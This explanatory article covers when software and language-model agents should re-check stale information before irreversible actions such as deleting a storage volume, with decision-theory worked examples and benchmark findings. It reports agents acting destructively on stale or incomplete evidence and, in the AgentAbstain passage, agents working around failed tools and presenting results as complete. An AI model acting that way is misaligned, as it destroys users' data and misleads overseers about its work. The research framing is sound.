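# How learned agents decide when to re-check their environment before irreversible actions

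## What re-checking means, and the three ways a check can be missing

Re-checking means looking at a fact again because it may have changed. It matters most just before an irreversible action, one whose effects are impossible or impractical to undo. Computer systems that act on their own must constantly decide whether to re-check. A system that learned its behaviour, instead of following rules that an engineer wrote, may not have learned to re-check.

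The example used throughout is invented. A company asks a software agent to reduce its cloud storage bill. At 14:00 the agent lists the company's storage volumes (virtual disks that cloud machines can attach and use) and finds that no machine is using one of them, vol-7. It then works through other items, and at 14:10 it is about to delete vol-7. The volume has no backup, and this storage service, unlike some, allows a volume to be deleted while in use. If a database server attached vol-7 at 14:06 and began writing customer records to it, the deletion will destroy those records. The section "Whether coding agents check before destructive commands" covers recorded incidents.

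A hazard is a state of the environment in which the intended action would do harm. Here, the hazard is vol-7 being in use. A check is an action taken to learn whether a hazard is present. The listing at 14:00 was a check, and a second listing at 14:10 would be a re-check. A re-check would take a second or two here and much longer elsewhere. The section "When a check is worth its cost" covers how to weigh that time.

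### Agents, policies and tool calls

An agent is a system that repeatedly receives observations and chooses actions, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose them. An engineer can write a policy by hand, or the agent can learn one through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy so that actions that led to more reward in the long run become more likely. This procedure has no separate rule for checking, so the agent will check its environment before acting only if doing so tended to increase its reward during training.

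A language-model agent works differently. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, define it as a system in which a large language model serves as the reasoning engine that selects and orders tool calls, sub-tasks or robotic actions. A tool call is a request in a fixed format which the surrounding software carries out: list the volumes, read a file, delete vol-7. The software then puts the result into the context window, the limited stretch of text that the model receives as input each time it produces output. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, write the context before step t as

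(p, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁),

a prompt p followed by each action a and the observation o that came back. The model has no other view of the storage account. As they point out, the observations are snapshots, and the things they describe can go on changing out of the agent's sight.

### What happens to a belief when nobody looks

An agent can seldom see the whole state of its environment. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give the case of a robot in an office building that is almost certain it stands in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh, and cannot tell which. Theorists call such an environment partially observable. The agent's belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible states. To update it, the agent works out how the environment may have moved on, then gives more weight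 to the states in which the new observation would have been likely:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

Here b(s) is the old probability of state s, T(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a leads from s to s′, and O(s′, a, o) is the chance of observing o after arriving in s′. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Without an informative observation, only the sum over T remains, and the belief drifts. Suppose, with made-up figures, that each minute there is a 1% chance that some machine attaches vol-7 and then keeps it attached. After t minutes without a look, the probability that the volume is in use is 1 − 0.99ᵗ, or about 9.6% after ten minutes. If a fresh listing is right 99 times in 100, the probability would fall to about 0.1% if the listing showed the volume free and rise to about 91% if it showed the volume in use. *Attention When You Need*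 (Matthew, Boominathan and colleagues, 2025) includes the same drift in its model of an agent that must spend attention to get informative observations. While the agent spends none, its yes-or-no readings are right half the time and carry no information, so its belief changes only according to the known rates of change.

An agent needs to store more than the most probable state. At 14:10 the most probable state is still that vol-7 is free, by about nine to one, so an agent that stored only this best guess would delete the volume without checking first. Kaelbling and colleagues argue more generally that an agent has to account for how uncertain it is to act well, because uncertainty can make a look worthwhile.

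Nothing makes a language-model agent do this arithmetic. Its belief, so far as it has one, is implicit in what it would do given its context, and the line that records vol-7 as unused is the same at 14:10 as it was at 14:00. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* that such agents treat their context as stationary by default. An agent may skip a tool call it needed, or repeat one for something like the radius of the Earth, which doesn't change.

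### Stale, noisy and merely assumed

An observation is stale when it was correct at the time but may no longer describe the environment. Liu and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which an observation is stale at step j if it is still in the context and differs from what reading the same source at step j would return. An agent cannot apply that test without rereading the source. The looser definition is more useful for deciding whether to re-check, because an agent can know without looking that ten minutes have passed and that volumes change owners. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) uses "stale" in a third sense, for an observation that is a certain number of turns old and so due for removal from the context, whether or not it is still true.

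A noisy observation may be wrong from the moment the agent makes it, as when the office robot mistakes a corridor for a corner. If the listing service randomly misses one attached volume in a hundred, a second listing immediately after the first will catch most of the errors. But it won't protect against staleness, because two matching listings made at 14:00 are both out of date once the server arrives at 14:06.

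A false assumption is not based on any observation. The agent may assume that nobody needs a volume that no machine uses, when the finance department detached vol-7 on purpose and keeps last year's accounts on it. A fresh, accurate listing would not correct that assumption. The agent would have to check something else, such as who owns the volume and why it exists.

### Three ways a check can be missing

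Suppose the agent deletes vol-7 at 14:10, destroying the customer records on it. An engineer reads the log to find out what happened to the check.

The agent may never have made a check. It may have skipped the listing and chosen vol-7 because the name looked temporary, or looked up vol-6 and assumed vol-7 was the same. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *From Evidence to Action*, using 656 invented cases in settings such as customer service, finance and healthcare. Under their scoring, looking up one charge establishes nothing about another, even if the amounts match. Across ten combinations of model and surrounding software, in cases that called for a single action, the agent acted before establishing everything required in 37% to 67% of the runs in which it acted at all. These figures include runs in which the agent had checked some of the facts as well as runs in which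 it had checked none. When the agent had complete evidence, it took the right action at least 93% of the time in nine of the ten combinations.

The failures do not seem to come from ignorance of the rule. Three of the combinations judged at least 95% of these cases correctly when Lin and colleagues showed them a proposed action and asked whether to allow, block or defer it. The same three handled at most 52% of the same cases properly when they had to gather the evidence and act for themselves.

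A check that ends in an error message also counts as never made, because the agent learned nothing about the hazard. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents hold back when they should, applies the same principle in its scoring guide. If a necessary tool keeps failing and the agent has no alternative, it should report the failure. An agent that works around the failure and presents the result as complete is not scored as holding back.

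The log may instead show, as in the original story, that the agent made the check and the result then went out of date. Everything in its context supported the deletion. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on 227 simulated tasks in which an event part-way through, such as a change in ticket prices, disrupts the plan. It reports three recurring errors, including "stale-state execution" and failure to verify after a change of plan, which is a check never made.

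An agent can also have the result and not use it. For example, it might list the company's machines at 14:09 for some other purpose, get output showing that vol-7 is attached to the database server, and delete vol-7 a minute later. Several experiments come close to this. Lin and colleagues took 43 of their cases and made one decisive record unavailable. The three agents still acted in roughly half of the runs (66), and in 65 of those they had called the tool that should have supplied the record, though Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the call may have come after the action in some runs. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) studied agents that run a scientific simulator. When the simulator's long output went to a file instead of into the context, the agents computed the correct value about as often but answered with it less often. *STALE* (2026)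 describes a case in which an agent memory system held an old entry about a user in Seattle and a newer one pointing to Austin, and the answer opened with advice for Seattle.

Sometimes the surrounding software loses the result. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) examined a system whose software destroyed a third of all tool results while the context window was 93% empty. If the 14:09 output was lost this way, the engineer still finds it in the log, although the model no longer had it at 14:10. The result then looks unused to the engineer, even though the model had no more information than if the check had never been run.

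Each kind of missing check needs a different remedy. A reminder to look helps an agent that never looked, and looking later helps one whose information expired. An agent that ignores a current reading may ignore the next one too. Liu and colleagues tested three models on 40 tasks, changing files just after the models had read them. With no notice of the change, the models reached the right answer in 15 to 24 tasks. A notice saying only that the file had changed raised this to between 23 and 31. When the software corrected the old text in the context, or removed it and made the model read the file again, all three models got all 40 right. The sample is small and the changes were staged, but the results suggest that telling an agent its information has expired often isn't enough to make it act on current information.

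### Checking, asking permission and thinking again

Before deleting vol-7, the agent could list the volumes again, ask the person in charge whether to go ahead, or review its own reasoning. Only the new listing is certain to provide information about the state of vol-7 at 14:10, though in ordinary speech all three are ways of making sure.

*Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) calls actions of this sort epistemic, a term borrowed from cognitive science. An epistemic action improves the basis for a later choice, whereas a pragmatic action advances the task. Turning a whole Rubik's cube to see its far side is epistemic, while twisting one of its layers is pragmatic. An agent that sees only one face can't learn the colours on the others by reasoning about that face. Likewise, it can't discover whatever happened to vol-7 at 14:06 by thinking more about the 14:00 listing.

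Kaelbling and colleagues' framework does not distinguish checking from acting, because every action both changes the world and yields information. A robot that drives on may discover a dead end by crashing into it. Likewise, deleting vol-7 would settle whether anybody was using it. But the information from an irreversible action arrives too late to be of use, so it still makes sense to have a separate word for looking first.

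An agent also can't always tell by reasoning whether an action has succeeded. If the delete command times out, the volume may or may not be gone. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) deals with this by having the software test whether the intended result already holds before the agent tries again.

Permission differs from a check because it concerns whether the agent may act. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that agents in high-stakes uses have a way to pause for human confirmation before irreversible actions. That is sensible, but the person who confirms may know no more than the agent does. In one variant of their experiment with the missing record, Lin and colleagues had the requester say that somebody had already checked the record and found it satisfactory. These agents did not accept that assurance in place of the record.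 The number of cases in which they acted fell from 23 of 43 to 6 for two of the agents and from 20 to 10 for the third.

Each of the three can succeed while the others fail:

- A new listing at 14:10 correctly shows vol-7 free. But the agent never asked the finance department, which would have refused, and going over its reasoning again did not expose the assumption that unused means unneeded.
- The manager, who has the authority, approves the deletion on the strength of the 14:00 listing that the agent pasted into its question. The server attached the volume at 14:06. The agent reviews its reasoning, finds that every step follows from the listing, and deletes the records with full permission.
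- A new listing shows vol-7 free and the manager approves the deletion of vol-7, but the command that the agent has drafted says vol-17. Only rereading its own work catches the slip.

### Two senses of attention

Whether an agent checks depends partly on what else it is attending to. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, notes that "attention" has many definitions, some of them conflicting, and proposes that their common core is the flexible control of limited computational resources. Here, attention means the limited sensing or processing capacity that an agent devotes to a source of information. In the model by Matthew and colleagues, an agent that devotes an amount of attention a gets a correct reading with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), which is 50% at a = 0 and about 95% at a = 3. For the storage agent, attending to vol-7 means using a tool call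 on it instead of on the next item.

The other sense refers to a mechanism inside a neural network. Most current language models are transformers, which *From generative AI to the brain* describes as powered by a mechanism called self-attention. For each position in the text, the network computes attention weights, which are numbers that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of information from the positions it can draw on. These weights cover only text that is already in the context, so putting more weight on the 14:00 listing doesn't update it, and its information is still ten minutes old.

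So attention weights cannot supply a check that the agent never made, or update an old one. They may be related to unused results, since in that version of the story the line about the database server was in the input but made no difference to the output. But this is a guess. Lin and colleagues recorded what evidence their agents had and what the agents then did, and they caution that this does not show what the model relied on internally.

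## Which actions cannot be undone, and how an agent can tell

*Revisable by Design* (2026) classes an action as irreversible if nothing can compensate for it, or if compensating for it would take too many resources. The second condition belongs in the definition because a loss is final for practical purposes if repairing it would take more than the lost thing was worth.

The same command can fall on either side of that line. Suppose that vol-7 did have a backup, made at 14:09 and stored in a separate account. Deleting the volume at 14:10 would then cost the company some restoration work and a minute of customer records. If the backup sat on vol-7 itself, the deletion would destroy both. And if the separate copy dated from the night before, the company would get its volume back without any of the records written since 14:06. (A real case, the PocketOS deletion, comes up in "Whether coding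 agents check before destructive commands".)

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. Somebody must have recorded that state in full, the agent must already be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. Backups don't help with the last requirement, because people who read a public message still remember it after it is deleted. The paper sorts actions into five classes, shown here with invented examples for the storage agent.

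| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing has changed | Listing the volumes |
| R1, restorable | The agent writes the recorded state back | Renaming vol-7 after noting the old name |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a bounded cost, reaches an acceptable equivalent | Leaving a storage plan that the company can rejoin for a fixed fee |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unbounded effort | Deleting vol-7 when only the provider's staff can restore it |
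| R4, irreversible | Nothing recalls the effect or compensates for it | Deleting vol-7 when its only backup is on it |

Waghmare and Sufi also tested some recoveries. In one test, a second writer changed a different paragraph of a file after the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file removed both the agent's edit and the second writer's work in all four versions of the file. In another test, they closed browser tabs containing unsaved text. Reopening the tab restored text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three restored text from a rich-text editor. These results show that an action's name is not enough to classify it. They don't show how often recovery fails in general, because Waghmare and Sufi picked these cases to test particular claims about undoing.

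Whether an action can be undone is a fact about the environment, and the agent's information about it can go out of date. A file deletion that could be undone at 14:00 may be permanent by 14:10 because the backup has expired.

### Why irreversibility gives waiting a value

An agent that will soon know more has a reason to delay an irreversible action, even one that looks worthwhile on average. Economists showed this for the development of wild land in 1974, in Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and in work by Henry. The value of the information gained by delaying is called quasi-option value. The OECD lists its three ingredients as uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more.

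Suppose, with made-up figures, that vol-7 costs $10 a month and the company looks two months ahead. There is a 10% chance that the finance department will need the contents in the second month, and replacing them would cost $150. The agent has three plans:

- Delete now. This saves $20 and carries an expected loss of $15, for a net gain of $5.
- Keep the volume for both months. This gains nothing.
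- Keep it for a month, by the end of which the finance department will have said whether it needs the volume, and delete it if not. This gains 0.9 × $10 = $9.

An agent that considers only the first two plans will delete now, although the third is better. This result doesn't depend on risk aversion, because the comparison uses only averages.

If the agent kept the volume for a month and learned nothing, deleting it then would save $10 against an expected loss of $15, so the agent would do best to keep it and gain nothing. The prospect of learning raises the value of waiting from $0 to $9, and this $9 increase is the quasi-option value. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguishes it from the value of information in the decision as a whole. That value is only $4 here ($9 minus $5), because an agent that expected to learn nothing would delete the volume at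 once and gain $5.

Whether the agent should wait depends on the replacement cost. Deleting now is worth $20 minus a tenth of that cost, so waiting is better once the cost exceeds $110. Deleting now is still better than keeping the volume for good until the cost reaches $200, so an agent that compares only "delete" and "keep" will delete too soon when the cost is between $110 and $200. If a separate backup reduced the cost to $20, deleting now would be worth $18 and waiting would be a mistake.

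Waiting also helps only if the information arrives. If the finance department never replies, the $9 benefit of waiting disappears and the agent should delete now. Fisher and Hanemann point out in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) that Arrow and Fisher assumed information about the consequences comes with time, whether or not anybody develops the land. That assumption fails when the agent needs to know whether a machine is using vol-7, because waiting without getting a new listing only makes the agent less sure.

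### Learning irreversibility from the order of events

A reinforcement learning agent starts out not knowing which of its actions are final. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, define the degree of reversibility of an action a in state s as the best chance, over all policies π, of getting back to s within K steps:

φ_K(s, a) = sup_π Pr(return to s within K steps | the agent took a in s)

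With no limit on the number of steps, a value of 1 means the action is reversible and 0 means it is irreversible. Working this out exactly is generally hard, so they instead estimate which of two events came first, which is easier.

Ferret (2021), in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, explains why the substitution works. A glass that falls off a table and shatters is always on the table first and on the floor second. A rubber ball bounces back, so in a random pair of observations either position may come first. A network that learns to put events in order will be nearly certain about the glass and close to 50% for the ball. The training goes as follows:

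1. Record the agent's runs, and pick two observations from the same run that are no more than a set number of steps apart.
2. Shuffle the pair, keeping a note of the true order.
3. Feed each observation through the same network to get a numerical summary of it, then feed both summaries to a second network, which outputs the probability that one came before the other.
4. Adjust the networks so that the true order becomes more probable, and repeat with new pairs.

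An agent can learn which actions are reversible without labels. It scores each action by estimating the probability that the state before the action appears again after the resulting state, given that both appear in the run. The score is close to 0 for the glass and 0.5 for the ball.

Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that the true score is at least half the chance that the agent, following its current policy, will return to where it was. A true score of 0.01 therefore means that this chance is at most 2%. But the agent may fail to return only because it never tries. They therefore assume that the agent takes every available action with a probability of at least ρ. Any action that can be reversed in K steps must then score at least ρᴷ/2. If ρ = 0.1, this bound is 0.0005 for K = 3, which a network might conceivably estimate, but 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ for K = 17, which is far too small to estimate. In practice,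 the designer picks a threshold for the score and sees how well it works.

The scores have two uses. *Reversibility-aware exploration* subtracts a penalty from the reward when a transition looks too hard to reverse, so the agent can still make the move if the reward is large enough. *Reversibility-aware control* rejects any action that scores below the threshold and samples from the policy again until an action passes.

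Grinsztajn and colleagues tried the penalty on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a warehouse keeper pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. Across 1,000 levels, adding the penalty to a standard learning agent visibly improved its performance, and the agent consistently solved every level. The test is hard because, according to Ferret, only about 1% of the actions are irreversible, and undoing one push against a wall takes 17 actions. He also estimates that about half of all levels need at least one irreversible push, so the agent must still have made those pushes despite the penalty.

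They tested the filter on a cart that has to keep a pole upright for up to 50,000 steps. With the filter removing bad actions at a threshold of 0.4, randomly chosen actions kept the pole up for all 50,000 steps. Two standard learning algorithms without the filter, DQN and M-DQN, lasted at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. The filter had learned from random runs that averaged 20 steps. In a small grid world where walking on grass permanently spoils it, an agent with the filter spoiled none throughout training, averaged over ten runs, but learned its task more slowly.

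These results are impressive for a method that needs no labels, though they all come from small simulated worlds. In the pole and grass tests, random behaviour repeatedly led to the irreversible events, which harmed no one.

### Where the order of events misleads

Grinsztajn and colleagues warn that if an agent always visits one state before another, the network will probably become nearly certain of the order, even when going back is easy. A storage agent that attaches volumes every morning and never needs to detach them would produce such data, even though one command would detach them. To avoid this problem, they rely on the agent's policy changing as it learns and on rewarding some randomness in its choices. An agent that follows a fixed office routine has neither safeguard, so its filter may block harmless actions.

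An irreversible action that never occurs in the training data is more dangerous. The order of two states is defined only if both appear in the same run. If no recorded run contains the deletion of a volume without a backup, the network has no example to learn from, but it will still output a score for that action. The runs might also include many deletions of backed-up volumes, each followed by a restoration, and the network could learn from them that deletion is reversible unless its observations included the backup. Gathering the missing examples would require destroying real data or building a simulator accurate enough to use instead.

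Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) raise another objection in *REVERSAL-BENCH*. An object that has fallen out of a robot's reach lies still, so each observation is identical to the next. No classifier can put identical observations in order, so it can't tell a lost object from one that is merely at rest. This matters more for a monitor that has to recognise when a robot is already stuck than for a decision made beforehand, since the move from table to floor still happens in only one direction.

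Their alternative is to save the state of a simulator, try to recover from there, and label the state irrecoverable if every attempt fails. A model trained with these labels predicted falls from a table with an AUROC between 0.976 and 0.996 in all but the easiest setting. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random dangerous case above a random safe one, and guessing gives 0.5. Yet in the hardest setting, about 95% of runs ended with the cube out of reach, with or without a safety override. The cube was already sliding and the arm couldn't get in front of it, so only an earlier decision could have helped.

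### Tools that declare themselves destructive

Software agents can get the information in another way, from the people who write their tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format in which programs called servers offer tools to language-model agents. A server can attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool, which Model Context Protocol (2026) reviews in a post on tool annotations:

- `readOnlyHint`: the tool changes nothing (default: false).
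- `destructiveHint`: its changes may destroy something, as opposed to only adding (default: true).
- `idempotentHint`: repeating the call with the same arguments is safe (default: false).
- `openWorldHint`: the tool deals with outside parties (default: true).

The defaults are cautious, so the agent's software should treat a tool without hints as destructive. Many servers supply no hints, and software varies in how strictly it honours the defaults. Software most often uses the hints to trigger a confirmation prompt. But the server's author writes the hints, and nothing enforces them. A server can declare a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files, so the specification requires software to distrust hints unless they come from a server it has reason to trust.

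Even an accurate hint about whether an action is destructive doesn't show whether the agent can undo it. Deleting vol-7 is destructive even if the agent can restore it from a backup. Sending an e-mail destroys nothing, but the sender can't undo it once the recipient has read it.

Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints of 481 tools into their five classes and compared the results with the classes in their own register. The classes differed for 118 tools, about a quarter. If R2 and above required approval, 20 tools would need it under the register but not under the hints, and 41 would need it under the hints but not under the register. These disagreements don't prove that the hints are wrong, because the register is itself a draft made with AI assistance. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of its entries, also with AI assistance, he gave the same class to only 75 and a higher one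 to 67.

A label can also take the current state into account. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a handwritten list of which tools undo which, under what conditions and with what loss. Before each call that would change something, it searches for a sequence of steps that would undo the call, scores the sequence by its weakest step, and blocks the call if the score is below 0.80. In simulated customer service, this check raised the scores of four of six models on airline tasks by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. But scores improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain, and the strongest model's score on retail tasks fell from 0.38 to 0.17. Task scores don't measure prevented harm, but a check that blocks every action it can't reverse will also block many that customers want.

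### Language models' own judgement

Without a reliable label, a language-model agent has to judge whether an action can be undone. *From Interaction to Impact* (2024) tested how well models could sort actions in phone apps into five degrees of reversibility. The models were right 47% to 67% of the time, depending on the model and the prompt. Those models are long out of date, and people found the question hard too, with the first two human annotators agreeing on only 55.5% of cases.

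Shaik and Venkataraman asked a similar question of Qwen2-VL, an older model that takes images as well as text. When they asked it directly whether the situation in a camera image was recoverable, it did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.52. A simple classifier they trained on the model's internal features scored above 0.95, so the features contained information that the model's answers didn't reflect. The visual detectors did not transfer to very different robot tasks.

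Newer evidence comes from agents' actions rather than their answers. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) gave agents requests that more than one item could match, and varied whether the verb named a reversible or an irreversible action. In one condition, four of 13 agents acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often with the reversible verb. Those agents seem to be more careful when the wording sounds final. That gives some protection, but an agent can't tell from the word "delete" whether vol-7 has a backup. The irreversible verb also didn't always make an agent raise a problem in time. In 63% of the runs where Qwen3.5-27B acted in another condition, its final message mentioned the other matching item, after the cancellation had gone through.

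## When a check is worth its cost

A check is useful only if its result could change what the agent does next. If the agent would delete the volume vol-7 whatever its size, measuring it is worth nothing, even when the agent is very uncertain about the size. Decision theorists define the value of information as how much better the agent's outcome would be, on average, if it had the answer before choosing. A check is worth making when this value exceeds its cost.

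Ronald Howard showed how to calculate the value of information in 1966, using the example of a company bidding for a contract. The company's own cost could be anything from 0 to 1, and its rivals' lowest bid anything from 0 to 2. If it knows neither figure, its best bid gives an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost first would add only 1/96, while learning the rivals' bid would add 27/96. The rivals' bid is only twice as uncertain, but knowing it is far more useful because the company can then bid just below it or stay out. Learning both would add 29/96, which is more than the sum of the two separate gains.

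The storage agent can face an extreme case of that last result. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a machine is using vol-7 and a separate 5% chance that the finance department needs it, and the agent won't delete the volume while either risk remains at 5%. Doing both checks can be worth a lot, but doing only one is worth nothing because the other risk would still prevent the deletion.

### Deleting, checking or leaving it alone

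At 14:10 the agent can delete vol-7 at once, list the volumes again and delete only if vol-7 is free, or leave it alone. Let G be the gain from deleting a free volume, L the loss from deleting one in use, p the probability that it is in use, and c the cost of the check. For now, assume that the check is never wrong and that nothing changes between the check and the deletion. (The section "Changes between the check and the action" drops the second assumption.) On average the three options bring:

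- Delete without checking: (1 − p)G − pL
- Check first: (1 − p)G − c
- Leave it alone: 0

Checking is better than deleting blind when the expected loss from deleting blind, pL, exceeds the cost of the check, c. It is better than leaving the volume alone when the expected gain from a safe deletion, (1 − p)G, exceeds c. The agent should check only if both conditions hold.

If G is $10 (one month's storage), L is $1,000 (the customer records) and c is $1, the agent should check whenever p is between 0.1% and 90%. A dollar is a high price for listing some volumes, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. At 14:10 p is about 9.5%, so deleting without checking would lose $86 on average, while checking first would gain $8.05.

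Without any way to check, the agent should delete only if p is below G/(G + L), or about 1%. Before subtracting its cost, a perfect check is worth pL or (1 − p)G, whichever is smaller. This value is highest at the same threshold, where both equal $9.90, so the agent should never make a check that costs more than that. A check is less useful when the agent is already sure whether the volume is free, because the answer will rarely change its decision.

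### How old an observation can be

The agent doesn't see p directly, but it knows how long ago it looked. If hazards arise at a steady rate r and then persist, a volume that was free t minutes ago is now in use with probability

p = 1 − e^(−rt)

This is the drift from the first section in a form that also works for fractions of a minute. Putting it into the two conditions gives two ages:

- Checking starts to pay at t = −ln(1 − c/L) / r
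- Checking stops paying at t = ln(G/c) / r

With r = 0.01 per minute, these times are 6 seconds and about 230 minutes. For the first 6 seconds after its last check, the agent may delete vol-7 without checking again. After that it should check first, and after about 230 minutes it should neither check nor delete the volume, because a check would cost $1 for less than a 10% chance of gaining $10.

The loss L affects only the first of these ages, and the gain G only the second. If a separate backup reduced L to $10, the agent could delete without re-checking for about 10.5 minutes, so at 14:10 it could still rely on the 14:00 listing. Both ages are proportionally shorter in an environment that changes more often. At r = 0.1, with the original L, they would be 0.6 seconds and 23 minutes.

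The advice to give up after 230 minutes depends on hazards persisting. If machines also release volumes, at a rate s, p levels off at r/(r + s). If s equals r, p never rises above 50%, so a check remains worth the dollar it costs however old the last look is. The 6-second limit hardly changes, because a machine that has just attached a volume has had little time to release it.

### When the check can be wrong

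A real check has two error rates. The miss rate m is the share of hazards that it fails to detect, and the false-alarm rate f is the share of safe cases in which it reports a hazard. An agent that checks and then deletes only on a clear report can expect

(1 − p)(1 − f)G − pmL − c

Checking first is better than deleting the volume unchecked when p(1 − m)L > c + (1 − p)fG. The left side is the expected loss that the check prevents, and the right side is the check's cost plus the expected gain lost to false alarms. Checking is better than leaving the volume alone when (1 − p)(1 − f)G > pmL + c.

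Suppose the listing misses half of all attached volumes and never gives a false alarm, and the agent can look only once. Checking is then worthwhile only while p is between 0.2% and about 1.8%, which is the case from 12 seconds to 1.8 minutes after the last look. The table gives this time range for other miss rates, still with no false alarms.

| Miss rate | Delete unchecked | Check first | Leave it alone |
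|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | up to 6 seconds | up to 230 minutes | after that |
| 1% | up to 6 seconds | up to 60 minutes | after that |
| 10% | up to 7 seconds | up to 8.5 minutes | after that |
| 50% | up to 12 seconds | up to 1.8 minutes | after that |
| No check available | up to 60 seconds | never | after that |

A 1% miss rate shortens the period when a check is worthwhile by almost three-quarters. False alarms do much less harm, because each one loses the agent a $10 saving rather than $1,000 of records. A listing that never missed a hazard but raised a false alarm for half of all free volumes would still be worth using from 36 seconds to 161 minutes.

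When a check is too unreliable to be worth making, the agent should delete without it between 6 and 12 seconds. From 1.8 minutes onwards, deleting without a check would be a bad mistake, and the agent should do neither. At 14:10, a clear report from the 50% listing would only lower p from 9.5% to 5.0%, still far above the 1% below which deleting is worthwhile. The agent would leave the volume alone after either report, so the report has no value. Checking, then deleting if the report is clear, would lose about $40 on average. An agent that compared this only with deleting blind, which would lose $86, would wrongly choose to check.

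A poor check should therefore lead to fewer deletions. If the volumes on the agent's list were last seen between zero and ten minutes ago, with all ages equally likely, the agent should delete about 95% of them with a perfect listing and about 18% with the 50% listing.

Medicine has used the same reasoning since 1975, when Pauker and Kassirer described their threshold approach to deciding whether to treat, test first, or do neither. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews the use of this approach for tuberculosis. Its formulas match the ones above, with "the patient has tuberculosis" in place of "the volume is free", but omit c. The paper adds that an expensive or harmful test may not be worth doing even where the formulas favour it.

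*Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* explains that a final test is useful only if its result can move the probability across the treatment threshold. If tuberculosis is so likely that the doctor would treat even after a negative result, the doctor should treat without testing. The 50% listing at 14:10 also can't move the probability across the threshold for acting, but in that case the agent should hold back whatever the result.

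These limits can change greatly with the stakes. De Rooij and colleagues report a study in which Boyles and colleagues gave clinicians hypothetical cases of patients with HIV and asked whether they would test, treat or do neither. The researchers used the answers to calculate the range of disease probabilities in which a rapid molecular test would be worthwhile. For a stable inpatient who might have tuberculosis outside the brain, the range was 8.2% to 97%. For an unstable inpatient, it was 0.08% to 23%, because a missed case is more dangerous in someone who is already very ill.

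### Looking more than once

The 50% listing is useless at 14:10 if the agent can look only once. Suppose instead that it can look as often as it likes, at $1 a look, and that each look misses a hazard independently of the others. This listing gives no false alarms, so an alarm means the volume is in use. Each clear report halves the odds that the volume is in use, so six in a row lower p from 9.5% to 5.0%, 2.6%, 1.3%, 0.65%, 0.33% and then 0.16%.

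The agent should stop looking once p is below 0.2%, because another look would then prevent less than $1 of expected loss. Reaching that point takes six clear reports. On average, deleting free volumes gains $9.05, hazards that all six looks miss cost $1.49, and the looks cost $5.62, which leaves just under $2. The agent should therefore start looking, even though one look alone would be worthless. With repeated looks, the 50% listing stays worth using until about 29 minutes after the last observation, instead of 1.8 minutes.

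An agent that judges each look on its own would never start checking, because it would still be unwilling to delete after each of the first three clear reports, and so none of those looks would seem useful. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) discusses this error in a problem like that of a gambler who chooses among slot machines and must pay to see what each pull has won. One more result usually won't change which machine the gambler thinks is best, so a gambler who values results one at a time stops paying too soon. The paper proposes estimating how many paid results in a row it would take to change the choice, then comparing their total cost with the expected loss from settling now. In the paper's simulations, this method never quite beat the alternatives, but it was more dependable when the price of seeing a result varied.

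The slot machines pay out at fixed average rates, so the best plan is to pay for checks for a while and then stop for good. The storage agent has to keep checking, because what it has learned about vol-7 goes out of date.

Statisticians call the general question a stopping problem. Wald's *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945) gave a rule for collecting observations until the evidence is strong enough to choose between two hypotheses. After each observation, the investigator calculates how much more probable the results so far would be under the first hypothesis than under the second. The investigator accepts the first hypothesis if this ratio is above an upper limit, accepts the second if it is below a lower limit, and otherwise takes another observation. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations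 on average. Wald's investigator sets the limits by choosing which error rates to accept, whereas the storage agent's limits follow from G, L and c.

Wald's method also works when checks can raise false alarms. If a listing misses 20% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 20% of safe cases, each clear report divides the odds of a hazard by four and each alarm multiplies them by four. One of each returns the odds to their starting value, so the agent doesn't have to abandon the deletion at the first alarm.

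All of this fails if the checks share their errors. Suppose the listing misses half of the attached volumes because it leaves out every volume attached through an older interface. A second listing will leave out the same ones. At 14:10, the first clear report lowers p to 5.0%, and a hundred more would not lower it further. An agent that treated those reports as independent would be practically certain that vol-7 was free.

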